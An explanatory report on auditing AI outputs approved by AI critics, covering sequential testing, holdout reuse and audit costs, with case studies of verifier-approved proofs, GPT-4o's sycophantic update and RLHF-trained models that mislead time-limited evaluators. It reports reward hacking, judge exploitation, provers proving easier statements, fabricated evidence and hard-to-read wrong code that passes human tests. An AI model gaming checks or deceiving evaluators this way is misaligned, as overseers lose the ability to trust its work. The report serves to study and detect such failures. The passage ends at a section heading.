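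A sequential test gives a decision, but the observed flaw rate when it stops is a biased estimate. A company that wants an estimate it can check at any time needs a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each review, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed a 95% chance of containing the true rate only if the sample size is fixed in advance.

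One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for each possible flaw rate, who bets against that rate at odds that would be fair if it were the true one. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The interval contains every rate whose gambler has not yet reached $20. It is wider than an ordinary interval because it allows for checking the results after every review. If experts find 20 flawed reports in 200, one standard construction gives an interval of about 4% to 19%, compared with 6% to 14% for an ordinary interval.

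Both methods assume that the flaw rate stays constant while the reviews accumulate, so the company should start a new test for each new version. They also use the flaw rate that experts observe, so if experts miss most flaws, the company has to set its limits for that observed rate, not the true rate.

### Reusing an audit set

An audit set stops being held out when its verdicts influence which generator the company releases, and the resulting bias can be large. If ten versions of the generator all have a true flaw rate of 15% and experts review 200 reports from each, the lowest observed rate will be about 11% on average.

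*Autorubric* (2026) scored ten checkpoints on the same 81 validation prompts and reported results for the best one, from step 25. It rightly cautions that these repeated measurements are descriptive and not independent confirmation.

Deciding when to stop training uses up an audit in the same way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the common ways analysts overfit to a test set. If the company stops at the first bad audit and goes back to the previous checkpoint, it has chosen that checkpoint partly because its audit went well. It needs new reviews to know that checkpoint's flaw rate.

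If the company reuses the same tasks in each audit, its developers may fix the problems experts found on those tasks without fixing similar problems elsewhere. The best remedy is to draw new tasks for each version. Experts have to judge each version's new reports in any case, so the only additional work is drawing the tasks. Once the company has replaced a set of tasks, it can use the old verdicts for training.

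Fresh samples are harder to justify when the company is testing a critic, because it can compare each revised critic with the same 200 stored verdicts at no extra cost. But after enough revisions, one of them will match those verdicts partly by luck. Dwork and colleagues devised a reusable holdout for such cases. It protects a test set by limiting what developers learn from it.

Under the Thresholdout method, developers never see the test set. They submit a measurement, such as a critic's error rate, and an algorithm compares its value on the training data with its value on the test set. If the two are close, the developers learn only that they are close. If not, they get the test-set value with random noise added. The number of measurements the test set can support grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number that fail this comparison grows no faster than the square of its size.

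A simpler rule based on the same idea is to retire the audit set the first time a version fails. Suppose developers learn only whether each version passed. If the company keeps using the set after failures, nine audits can produce 2⁹, or 512, different histories, and the developers might build a different tenth version after each. To limit the risk of a misleading tenth result, the company has to allow for all 512. If it retires the set at the first failure, the tenth audit can only follow nine passes. The total risk of a misleading result across ten audits is then at most ten times the risk for one, so a 0.5% risk for each keeps the total to at most 5%.

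Limited disclosure makes problems harder to fix, since it withholds the experts' explanations, which developers need most. The company can give developers the full comments on some reviews and only a pass or fail on the rest.

Using verdicts for training can be very effective. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with a weak test that could be cheated and a reliable test that took too many resources to run on every answer. They used a limited budget of reliable tests on problems where few of a model's attempts had passed the weak test, because training reinforces rare successes most strongly, and they penalized each cheat they caught. On an arithmetic task, this method came within about two points of the accuracy reached by checking every passing answer, while using 28% as many reliable tests. On programming problems, it reduced cheating to near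 zero, whereas random checks of single answers with the same penalty and budget rule left it at 46% to 56%.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test problems, and a company that trains on expert verdicts needs separate reviews too. They assumed the expensive test was reliable, but the company can't assume that about its experts' verdicts.

### Acting on a bad result

The company should decide how it will respond to a bad audit result before it sees one. When an audit result is bad, the company should pause training, stop releasing reports from the affected version, and have another expert confirm the flaws. Drawing a new sample in the hope of a better result would undo the audit's protection against being misled by chance.

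When an audit fails, every report approved since the last clean audit is in doubt. If the company approved 10,000 reports in that time and the flaw rate had reached 15%, about 1,500 flawed reports may already be in use. The company should tell the people relying on the reports in doubt and review the most consequential ones first.

To find out when the problem began, the company can audit saved checkpoints. If the last clean audit was 16 checkpoints before the failed one, it can audit the checkpoint midway between them, then keep halving the range that contains the change. Four audits are enough if the problem persisted once it appeared and each audit reaches the right answer.

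An AI system that reads the training logs can narrow down when exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested one that was given the prompts, outputs, scores and grading criteria, but not the planted bias. The system's best version compared early outputs with late ones and placed the start of exploitation within 20 steps of the reference point on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases.

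The repair depends on the cause. The company can return to an earlier checkpoint, fix a faulty environment as the MiMo developers did, or retrain the critic on expert comparisons of high-scoring outputs. Bai and colleagues retrained their critic because its training data included few such outputs. The repaired version then needs an audit with a fresh sample.

In April 2025, expert testers warned OpenAI about an update it was preparing for GPT-4o, but the company had no rule for acting on their warning. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

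OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI launched the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. The company considered holding the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" but launched it because the users had responded positively.

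OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The favorable user test was weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained partly on such ratings, so the test shared a bias with the reward. The expert testers were a more independent check, but their review was informal, with no random sample, no definition of a flaw and no threshold for stopping the launch. It therefore gave OpenAI only a vague unease to weigh against the favorable numbers.

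A formal audit might have given the experts' concern more weight, but it might still have missed the problem, because testers who did not identify sycophancy in conversation might not have marked it in a sample either. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even on qualitative evidence and even when user tests look good.

### What an audit costs

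The cost of an audit is roughly:

cost = reports × reviewers per report × hours per review × hourly cost + fixed costs

Fixed costs include recruiting experts, writing criteria and preparing the reports. Review time varies widely. Goel and colleagues' study used up to 2.25 expert hours per pair of research plans, whereas each Lean expert in *FormalAlign* spent just over two minutes per pair of statements.

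The table gives the cost of reviewing 200 reports at an assumed $150 an hour, without fixed costs.

| Review of each report | Expert hours per report | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, half an hour | 0.5 | 100 | $15,000 |
| Three experts, 45 minutes each | 2.25 | 450 | $67,500 |
| One expert, four hours | 4 | 800 | $120,000 |
| Two experts, eight hours each | 16 | 3,200 | $480,000 |

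Sequential testing can reduce these costs. At 2.25 hours per report, stopping after an average of 55 reports instead of reviewing 95 saves 90 hours per audit. Over ten checkpoints, that is 900 hours, or $135,000.

Auditing a sample takes little expert time only in comparison with checking every output, and it measures the overall flaw rate rather than whether a particular output is correct. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He says he would not rely on it and would prefer ten papers a year with formally verified proofs. At four hours per paper, checking all 100 would take 400 hours a day, the work of 50 full-time reviewers. A sample audit could estimate the 1% flaw rate in far less time, but a mathematician still would not know whether the one theorem they want to build on is sound.

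Cost also affects how often to audit. Suppose an audit costs A, an exploit starts with probability λ at each training step, and each step after that wastes an amount L. If the company audits every T steps and every audit detects the exploit, it runs for T/2 steps on average. For exploits that are rare within one interval, the expected cost per step is about:

A/T + λLT/2

The average cost per step of audits and wasted steps is lowest when the interval between audits is T = √(2A/(λL)), where A is the cost of an audit, λ is the average number of exploits that start per step, and L is the cost of each wasted step. For example, if an audit costs $20,000, an exploit starts on average once in 500 steps, and each wasted step costs $2,000, the best interval is 100 steps. Because T grows with the square root of A, audits that cost four times as much should happen half as often.

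If each audit has a 50% chance of detecting the exploit, the average delay rises from half an interval to one and a half intervals, and the best interval falls to 58 steps. The best interval is even shorter if people rely on the generator's reports during training, because L then includes the harm from flawed reports as well as the wasted computing.

### Depth against breadth

With a fixed number of expert hours, the company can review many reports quickly or a few thoroughly. Suppose it has 200 hours and 5% of its reports are flawed. Its experts could do 400 half-hour reviews and catch 20% of the flawed reports they read, or do 50 four-hour reviews and catch 70%.

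A quick review finds a flaw with probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so 400 quick reviews have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of finding at least one. A thorough review finds a flaw with probability 0.035, so 50 thorough reviews have an 83% chance. The quick reviews also find more flaws on average, 4 compared with 1.75. If both detection rates are known and there are no false alarms, the quick reviews estimate the flaw rate more precisely too, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points compared with 3.7.

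This advantage depends on flaws that an expert can spot in half an hour, and optimization against a critic tends to remove those. If the detection rate of quick reviews falls to 2%, the chance that any of 400 quick reviews finds a flaw drops to 33%. The table assumes that thorough reviews still detect 70%, and it includes a plan that divides the hours equally between quick and thorough reviews.

| Plan for 200 hours | Quick reviews detect 20% | Quick reviews detect 2% |
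|---|---|---|
| 400 quick | 98% | 33% |
| 200 quick and 25 thorough | 95% | 66% |
| 50 thorough | 83% | 83% |

Quick reviews are better for finding a flaw as long as they detect more than about 9% of flawed reports. Optimization might also make thorough reviews less effective. But even if it halved their detection rate to 35%, a set of 50 would have a 59% chance of finding at least one flaw, still well above 33%.

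If the detection rate fell from 20% to 2% and the company still used 20% to correct its results, it would estimate a flaw rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

False alarms reduce the advantage of quick reviews. If the experts still detect 20% of flawed reports but also wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, 400 quick reviews would flag about 23 reports, of which only 4 are flawed. Checking each flagged report with a four-hour review would take another 92 hours. To stay within 200 hours in total, the company could give only about 274 reports a quick review. If the thorough reviews confirmed 70% of the flaws found by the quick ones, the chance of confirming at least one would be 85%, hardly better than the 83% from thorough reviews alone. If they confirmed all of them, which is plausible because checking a suspected flaw is easier than finding it, the chance would be 94%.

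## What audits of critic-approved work have found

When people have checked work that an AI critic approved, they have rejected anywhere from none of it to more than two thirds. Most of the evidence concerns outputs that a critic selected. The smaller body of evidence on generators trained against a critic rarely includes a flaw rate.

### Solutions to 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of every stage of review. Aletheia's verifier, a critic that reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then reviewed those 212. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question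 was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 solutions in the middle row answered versions of the problems that Erdős did not intend, often trivial ones. Usually Aletheia had interpreted a technical term in a valid way that differed from the database's convention, which it had not been given. In other cases the mistake was in the database or in Erdős's own writing. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as Erdős had printed it in a 1995 paper, but outside experts told the team that he had meant a different problem.

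The flaw rate therefore depends on what counts as a flaw. It is 68.5% if only incorrect mathematics counts, and 93.5% if failing to solve the intended problem also counts. It rises to 97.5% if already known results count too, because eight of the 13 solutions to the intended problems were already in the literature. Three of the five that seemed new solved only part of a problem.

The review had two stages. In the first, mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the problem's field worked quickly, accepting noisier judgments to cut the pool to 27 candidates. A smaller group of domain experts then checked those candidates carefully and consulted outsiders when a solution was correct but might not be new. Since 63 solutions were technically correct, at least 36 of them never reached the specialists, presumably because the first-stage graders saw that they answered the wrong question.

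This design makes the 68.5% figure less certain than a count of 200 suggests. A sound proof that a non-specialist wrongly rejected stayed among the 137, and a proof of a trivial version that a non-specialist wrongly accepted probably stayed among the 50. The team could have measured both errors by sending specialists a random sample from each group. The graders also saw only responses that the verifier had passed, so its verdict was not hidden from them.

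Finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem took longer than any other step, including checking the mathematics. That step substantially reduced the count of meaningful solutions and cut the count of new ones from nine to five, so an audit that stopped after checking the proofs would have reported more successes.

The figures also imply that the verifier passed at least 22% of flawed responses. It rejected 488 responses, and if all of those were flawed, the 137 flawed responses it passed were 22% of a total of 625. If some of the rejected responses were sound, the true share is higher. The critic that Fang and colleagues audited on textbook proofs passed only about 7% of flawed proofs.

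### Seventeen approvals out of seventeen

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. It describes an open-source system in which some AI agents write proofs and others check them. Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects with no known solutions. When the verifier rejects a proof, the prover reads the verifier's report and tries again, so the system revises proofs as well as selecting them. In runs that used GPT-5.5 for both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of the 214 proofs it examined. The experts who had contributed the problems accepted all 17.

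Finding all 17 proofs sound rules out flaw rates above 16% with 95% confidence, by the earlier formula for a sample without flaws. It doesn't rule out a flaw rate of 10%, because a system with that rate would still produce 17 sound proofs about 17% of the time.

If the experts notice only half of all flaws, the limit rises to 32%. The proofs are also probably not independent, since QED fully solved only five of the 18 projects. If the 17 proofs count as only five independent ones, the limit is 45%. An and colleagues asked for at most one verdict on each problem outside probability theory, which suggests that many of the 17 proofs came from the ten probability projects, all contributed by a single expert.

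Even so, chance cannot explain the difference from the Erdős study. If 68.5% of proofs were flawed, the probability of 17 sound proofs in a row would be about three in a billion.

One likely reason is that QED's verifier compares the original problem word by word with the statement the proof establishes, and fails the proof if they differ. An and colleagues had seen provers change a quantifier or add an assumption and then prove the easier statement, which they regard as a form of reward hacking. The verifier also looks up each cited theorem in its source before checking the argument step by step. It accepted 8% of the proofs it checked, while Aletheia's verifier accepted 30% of responses.

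The experts had posed the problems themselves, so they knew what each question meant and could judge whether a proof answered it. This gave them an advantage over a grader who has to reconstruct Erdős's intentions. But they were collaborators on the project who knew that QED had produced the proofs, and they had an interest in seeing their own problems solved. An and colleagues also give no expert verdicts on the 197 proofs that the strict verifier rejected, so the number of valid proofs among them is unknown.

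### AI-written papers in peer review

An existing peer review process can supply the judges for research papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. With the organizers' consent, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference. The reviewers handled 43 papers and knew that some were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

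The test provides little evidence about critic-approved work in general, because the researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They selected the final three papers for fit with the workshop's topic, code that correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three average submissions would get in 97% of the time, if their chances were independent. In their own review, the researchers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

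Their test of the system's AI critic, the Automated Reviewer, is more informative for anyone who plans to optimize against it. They compared its decisions with the conference's own on papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in its training data. The figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
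| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Accepts a paper that deserves rejection | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that deserves acceptance | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad papers, so it hides a difference in the kinds of mistakes reviewers make. Human reviewers mostly err by rejecting acceptable papers, while the Automated Reviewer mostly errs by accepting weak ones. Selecting papers that a reviewer accepts exploits the second kind of error. If verdicts were independent, a generator submitting three weak papers would get at least one past the Automated Reviewer 89% of the time, compared with 43% for the human reviewers. *BadScientist* used fabricated papers to exploit the same leniency in other AI reviewers.

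### A generator that learned its judge's mistakes

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) caught a generator exploiting its critic during training. They trained a small model to pose as a customer and provoke an AI flight-booking assistant into breaking company rules. They call this model an auditor, but it is the generator in this report's terms because it earned a reward for each violation the checks recorded. Ordinary code checked 16 of the 20 rules, and an AI judge helped check the other four, such as the rule that the assistant must get explicit confirmation before changing a booking.

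Two of the researchers then labeled 208 cases from 85 conversations under those four rules. They disagreed on one, which left 207 to compare with the judge.

| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge flagged nothing | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 159 cases (77%), while the people flagged 42 (20%). Only 24% of the judge's flags were right, and none were right for the rule on confirming changes. The judge had looked reliable in an earlier test, where repeated calls on the same conversations gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but such a test can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time.

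Nobody labeled a matching set from before training, so the gap between 77% and 20% does not by itself show that training made anything worse. The evidence for exploitation comes from the rule on confirming changes. Under one training algorithm, GRPO, the judge's count of violations of this rule rose from 133 to 302 over successive checkpoints, but a code check confirmed none of them. In the final evaluation, the assistant held or booked a flight only nine times in 50 conversations, so it had few opportunities to break the rule.

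The same judge caused no such rise with another algorithm, DPO, so a badly biased critic does not always lead to exploitation. How much the judge's errors matter also depends on the measure. The researchers' main measure was the share of the 20 rules that the assistant broke at least once. When they replaced the judge with code, that share fell from 60% to 55% for the best trained models, a difference of one rule. A raw count of violations would have included hundreds of false ones.

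The two annotators who did this check were insiders. Mishra and colleagues report that the two worked independently, but do not say how the cases were chosen or whether the annotators could see the judge's verdicts. The code check is better evidence on the confirmation rule because it did not depend on the annotators' judgment.

### A real improvement with a cost

Training against an AI critic can also produce work that experts prefer. In the project at Meta, Goel and colleagues found that experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of blinded comparisons. The experts also scored each plan from 1 to 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The average score rose from 7.31 before training to 7.89 after it.

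The results by criterion show where the critic's scores misdirected the training. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for addressing the stated requirements in 77.1% of comparisons and for their likely research outcomes in 73.4%. They found its plans clearer to carry out in only 43.7%, and feasibility was the weakest criterion. During training, the critic's score for cost and effort efficiency had risen while the score from Claude, the stronger model outside the training loop, had fallen. The experts' judgment of feasibility is consistent with Claude's scores.

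The plans lacked simplicity even though the critic's instructions covered it. Efficiency was one of seven general guidelines that the critic applied to every plan, and experts rated 84% of the plan-specific requirements as at least necessary. The critic was bad at judging efficiency. If the experts had compared the plans only on overall quality, the audit would have shown the improvement but not the loss of simplicity that came with it.

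The gains also differed by criterion in the 2024 essay experiment by Pan and colleagues. For GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which human ratings kept rising along with the critic's. Human ratings for depth, detail and style leveled off after one round or fell in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues traced the inflated scores partly to the context the critic was given. The gap between the critic's scores and the human readers' was clear when the writer and the critic had the same earlier drafts and comments, but it was not statistically significant when one had more of this history than the other. A copy of the critic that received one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones. QED's verifier likewise receives only the problem and the finished proof. A company that allows revision can easily withhold earlier drafts and comments from its critic,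 but the evidence that this helps comes from an old model and 23 starting essays.

### Right answers by the wrong method

A critic that only compares final answers with an answer key will approve a correct answer however it was reached. Ren and colleagues asked specialists whether solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry had replaced the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fit. They chose 300 solutions by three leading models of the time, deliberately including many that an AI auditor had flagged, and shuffled them so that the specialists judged blind. Each solution went to one of 21 specialists with doctorates in the relevant field.

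The experts confirmed shortcuts in 103 solutions. The final detector, a vote among three AI models, missed 40 of these (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). It caught 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. A typical shortcut in chemistry is to recall a plausible compound and check that it fits the data without ruling out others. This leaves fewer traces in the text than a numerical search does, which may explain the lower detection rate in chemistry.

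Ren and colleagues then ran the detector on 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Among solutions with the correct final answer, the share it flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. They call these figures lower bounds because the detector's misses outnumber its false alarms. That was true in the expert sample, where about a third of the solutions used shortcuts. But at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions used shortcuts.

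Correcting for reviewer error would raise GPT-4.1's figure from 44.1% to about 61% but lower Claude Opus 4.7's from 21.2% to about 10%. Gemini's 8.2% is below the false-alarm rate, so its corrected figure would be negative. Gemini's figure is this low partly because no model judged its own solutions, so only the other two judges voted on Gemini's, and both had to agree before the detector flagged a solution.

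The correction is also unreliable here. The expert sample contained extra solutions that an AI had flagged, which probably raised the false-alarm rate. On easy problems, the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far below 17%. The figures support the broad claim that shortcuts are common on hard problems, but they can't bound the rate for a particular model.

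A test that does not rely on the detector provides better support. When the researchers told models to abstain if they could not give a rigorous derivation, the models' accuracy on a hard set of mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and they abstained on 27.3% of the problems. Some of those abstentions may have been overcautious, but the models had probably used shortcuts to get many of the answers they lost.

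Whether a shortcut counts as a flaw depends on the purpose of the work. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size by taking the sixth root of that number, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the answer is certainly correct, and someone who only needed the primes would have no reason to reject it.

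### OpenAI's mathematics after release

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published two large sets of AI-generated mathematics that outsiders could check. On August 1 it announced ten results by an internal model, with a Lean proof of each main result. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 written assessments of the ten chapters. None reported a substantive error in a main result that held up under further checking.

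Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew an objection to chapter 6 after inspecting the typeset page. The chapter states a condition on the probability of failure, marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed failure to success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which could even have a counterexample. A held-out audit can produce the same kind of false alarm, so whoever confirms a flaw should check the original document.

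One of Chapter 8's two reviewers asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Neither found an error, and the theorem has a Lean proof, so they disagreed about whether a reader can verify the written argument. Sienicki and Sienicki record this as incomplete verification and decline to average the two recommendations.

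The 18 assessments should not be counted as 18 independent audits. Three chapters had only one assessment each, the depth of checking varied, and reviewers knew where the proofs came from. The two authors also wrote some of the public record they assessed. Later research provides a different kind of check. For example, one paper proved stronger versions of the hardness results in chapter 7, and these imply OpenAI's weaker ones if the definitions match.

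On October 6, OpenAI posted the second, much larger set, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). A day later it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

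OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%), but this doesn't measure how many are flawed, because nobody has reported reviewing a random sample. Some of the corrected manuscripts also had errors that invalidated their conclusions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he was concerned about the rest of the proofs and expected some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

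Outside mathematicians have chosen what to review based on their interests. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. His selection was sensible given limited time, but findings from it can't be generalized to the other 692. If specialists had checked a random sample of 59 unformalized manuscripts, found no flaws, and missed none, the result would have ruled out a flaw rate above 5% for that group.

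### Why the flaw rates cannot be pooled

The table sets the evidence side by side. It lists blinding only where it concerns the origin of the work or the critic's verdict.

| Source | How the outputs arose | Who judged | Sample | Blinded | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Selected by an AI verifier | Mostly non-specialists, then specialists | All 212 approved responses | No | 137 of 200 flawed |
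| An and colleagues | Revised and selected by an AI verifier | Experts who posed the problems | All 17 approved proofs | No | None rejected |
| Lu and colleagues | Filtered by people | Workshop reviewers | Three chosen papers | Yes | One above the threshold |
| Pan and colleagues | Revised on a critic's comments | Readers with humanities backgrounds | All drafts, shuffled | Yes | Critic's scores too high, especially for GPT-3.5 |
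| Goel and colleagues | Trained against a critic | Machine-learning experts | Plans for 100 test goals | Yes | Trained model preferred in 70% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Trained against a partly AI-judged reward | Two of the researchers | 207 cases, selection not described | Not reported | 121 of 159 flags wrong |
| Ren and colleagues | Not optimized in the study | Specialists with doctorates | 300 solutions, enriched | Yes | Detector missed 40 of 103 shortcuts |
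| Sienicki and Sienicki | Published with Lean proofs | Reviewers in one project | All ten chapters | No | No confirmed error in a main result |
| Infobae | Selected by OpenAI for publication | OpenAI and outside mathematicians | No stated rule | No | Three of 722 withdrawn |

Even the two most similar studies can't be meaningfully pooled. Feng and colleagues found flaws in 137 of 200 responses, and An and colleagues found none in 17. The pooled rate of 63% matches neither system's rate and mostly reflects the larger size of Feng and colleagues' study.

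The flaw rate among approved responses also depends on how often the generator succeeds before the critic sees its work. If Aletheia's verifier rejected no sound responses, at most about one in ten of Aletheia's responses was sound. If the same verifier, still passing 22% of flawed responses and all sound ones, had judged responses to easier problems that the generator solved half the time, the flaw rate among approved responses would have been 18% instead of 68.5%.

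The word "flawed" can also refer to different problems, such as an invalid proof, a valid proof of the wrong statement, a reported violation that never happened, or a correct answer reached by an unwanted method. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that successes differ in kind. Solving a benchmark theorem, finishing a formalization project and settling an open question each need separate evidence, so they do not form a single scale of ability.

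The judges probably also caught very different shares of the flaws. They included a non-specialist reading quickly, an expert who posed the problem and a workshop reviewer, and none of these studies planted errors to measure their detection rates. None of the studies asked outside experts to count the flaws in a random sample of outputs that a training critic had approved, either. A company that trains its generator against a critic therefore can't use any flaw rate in the table as an estimate of its own.

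## Evidence that RLHF-trained models mislead time-limited evaluators

Researchers can measure how often people miss flaws by counting the wrong outputs they approve on tasks with known answers. The most direct experiment of this kind compared people's verdicts on a model's outputs before and after RLHF, which trains the model against a critic that imitates human preferences. People approved many more of the wrong outputs after the training. If experts also approved more wrong outputs from one audit to the next, a company could report an improvement that had not happened. Other researchers have since found serious faults in how the experiment's models were trained, and the two groups disagree about how much of the result still holds.

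### False approvals before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two tasks. In the first, a model received a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, a question about it and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset in which groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, determined each correct answer. The model's two options were that answer and the wrong answer that had drawn the most votes.

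In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming challenges. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, written by people without a time limit.

The generators were small open models, Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples, then ran reinforcement learning in three settings. Two settings used the reading questions but had different critics. One critic was task-specific, trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The other was general, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses and pick the better one.

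For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a critic, so they based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated less well with human verdicts (0.49).

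For 250 items from each dataset, human evaluators then judged outputs produced before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a trial. For programming, they hired 20 computer science or electronic engineering students and kept 10, dropping those who were careless or who submitted work that looked like ChatGPT's.

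The readers could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. No evaluator knew which version of the model had produced an output or judged the same item twice. Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

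| Setting | False approvals, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific critic | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general critic | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any setting. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reward design, cites figures from the study in which correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general critic.

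The false-approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only items that both versions got wrong. In the first setting, the evaluators' detection rate therefore fell from 59% to 35%. Each rate is based on about 100 items, and differences of 18 points or more are unlikely to occur by chance in a sample that size.

The reading task was hard. Evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers even before the model was trained against the task-specific critic, and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. They had three minutes, so they could only skim a 5,000-token passage that takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read.

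### How the trained models won approval

In question answering, both the original model and the trained model invented evidence. Evaluators often found the original model's inventions nonsensical or irrelevant, but the trained model's were more convincing. On a question about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed with it, citing those statistics as the reason.

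The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, so evaluators could be misled even if they checked a quotation against the text. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, revealing the mistake.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. This is unsurprising, because training rewarded the model for passing easy tests, and people write easy tests when they have ten minutes.

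The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In one case, the model wrote a wrong program both before and after training. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and was organized clearly enough for evaluators to locate the error. The later one passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluators tried. The trained model also tended to avoid mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

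### Effort checks and a control

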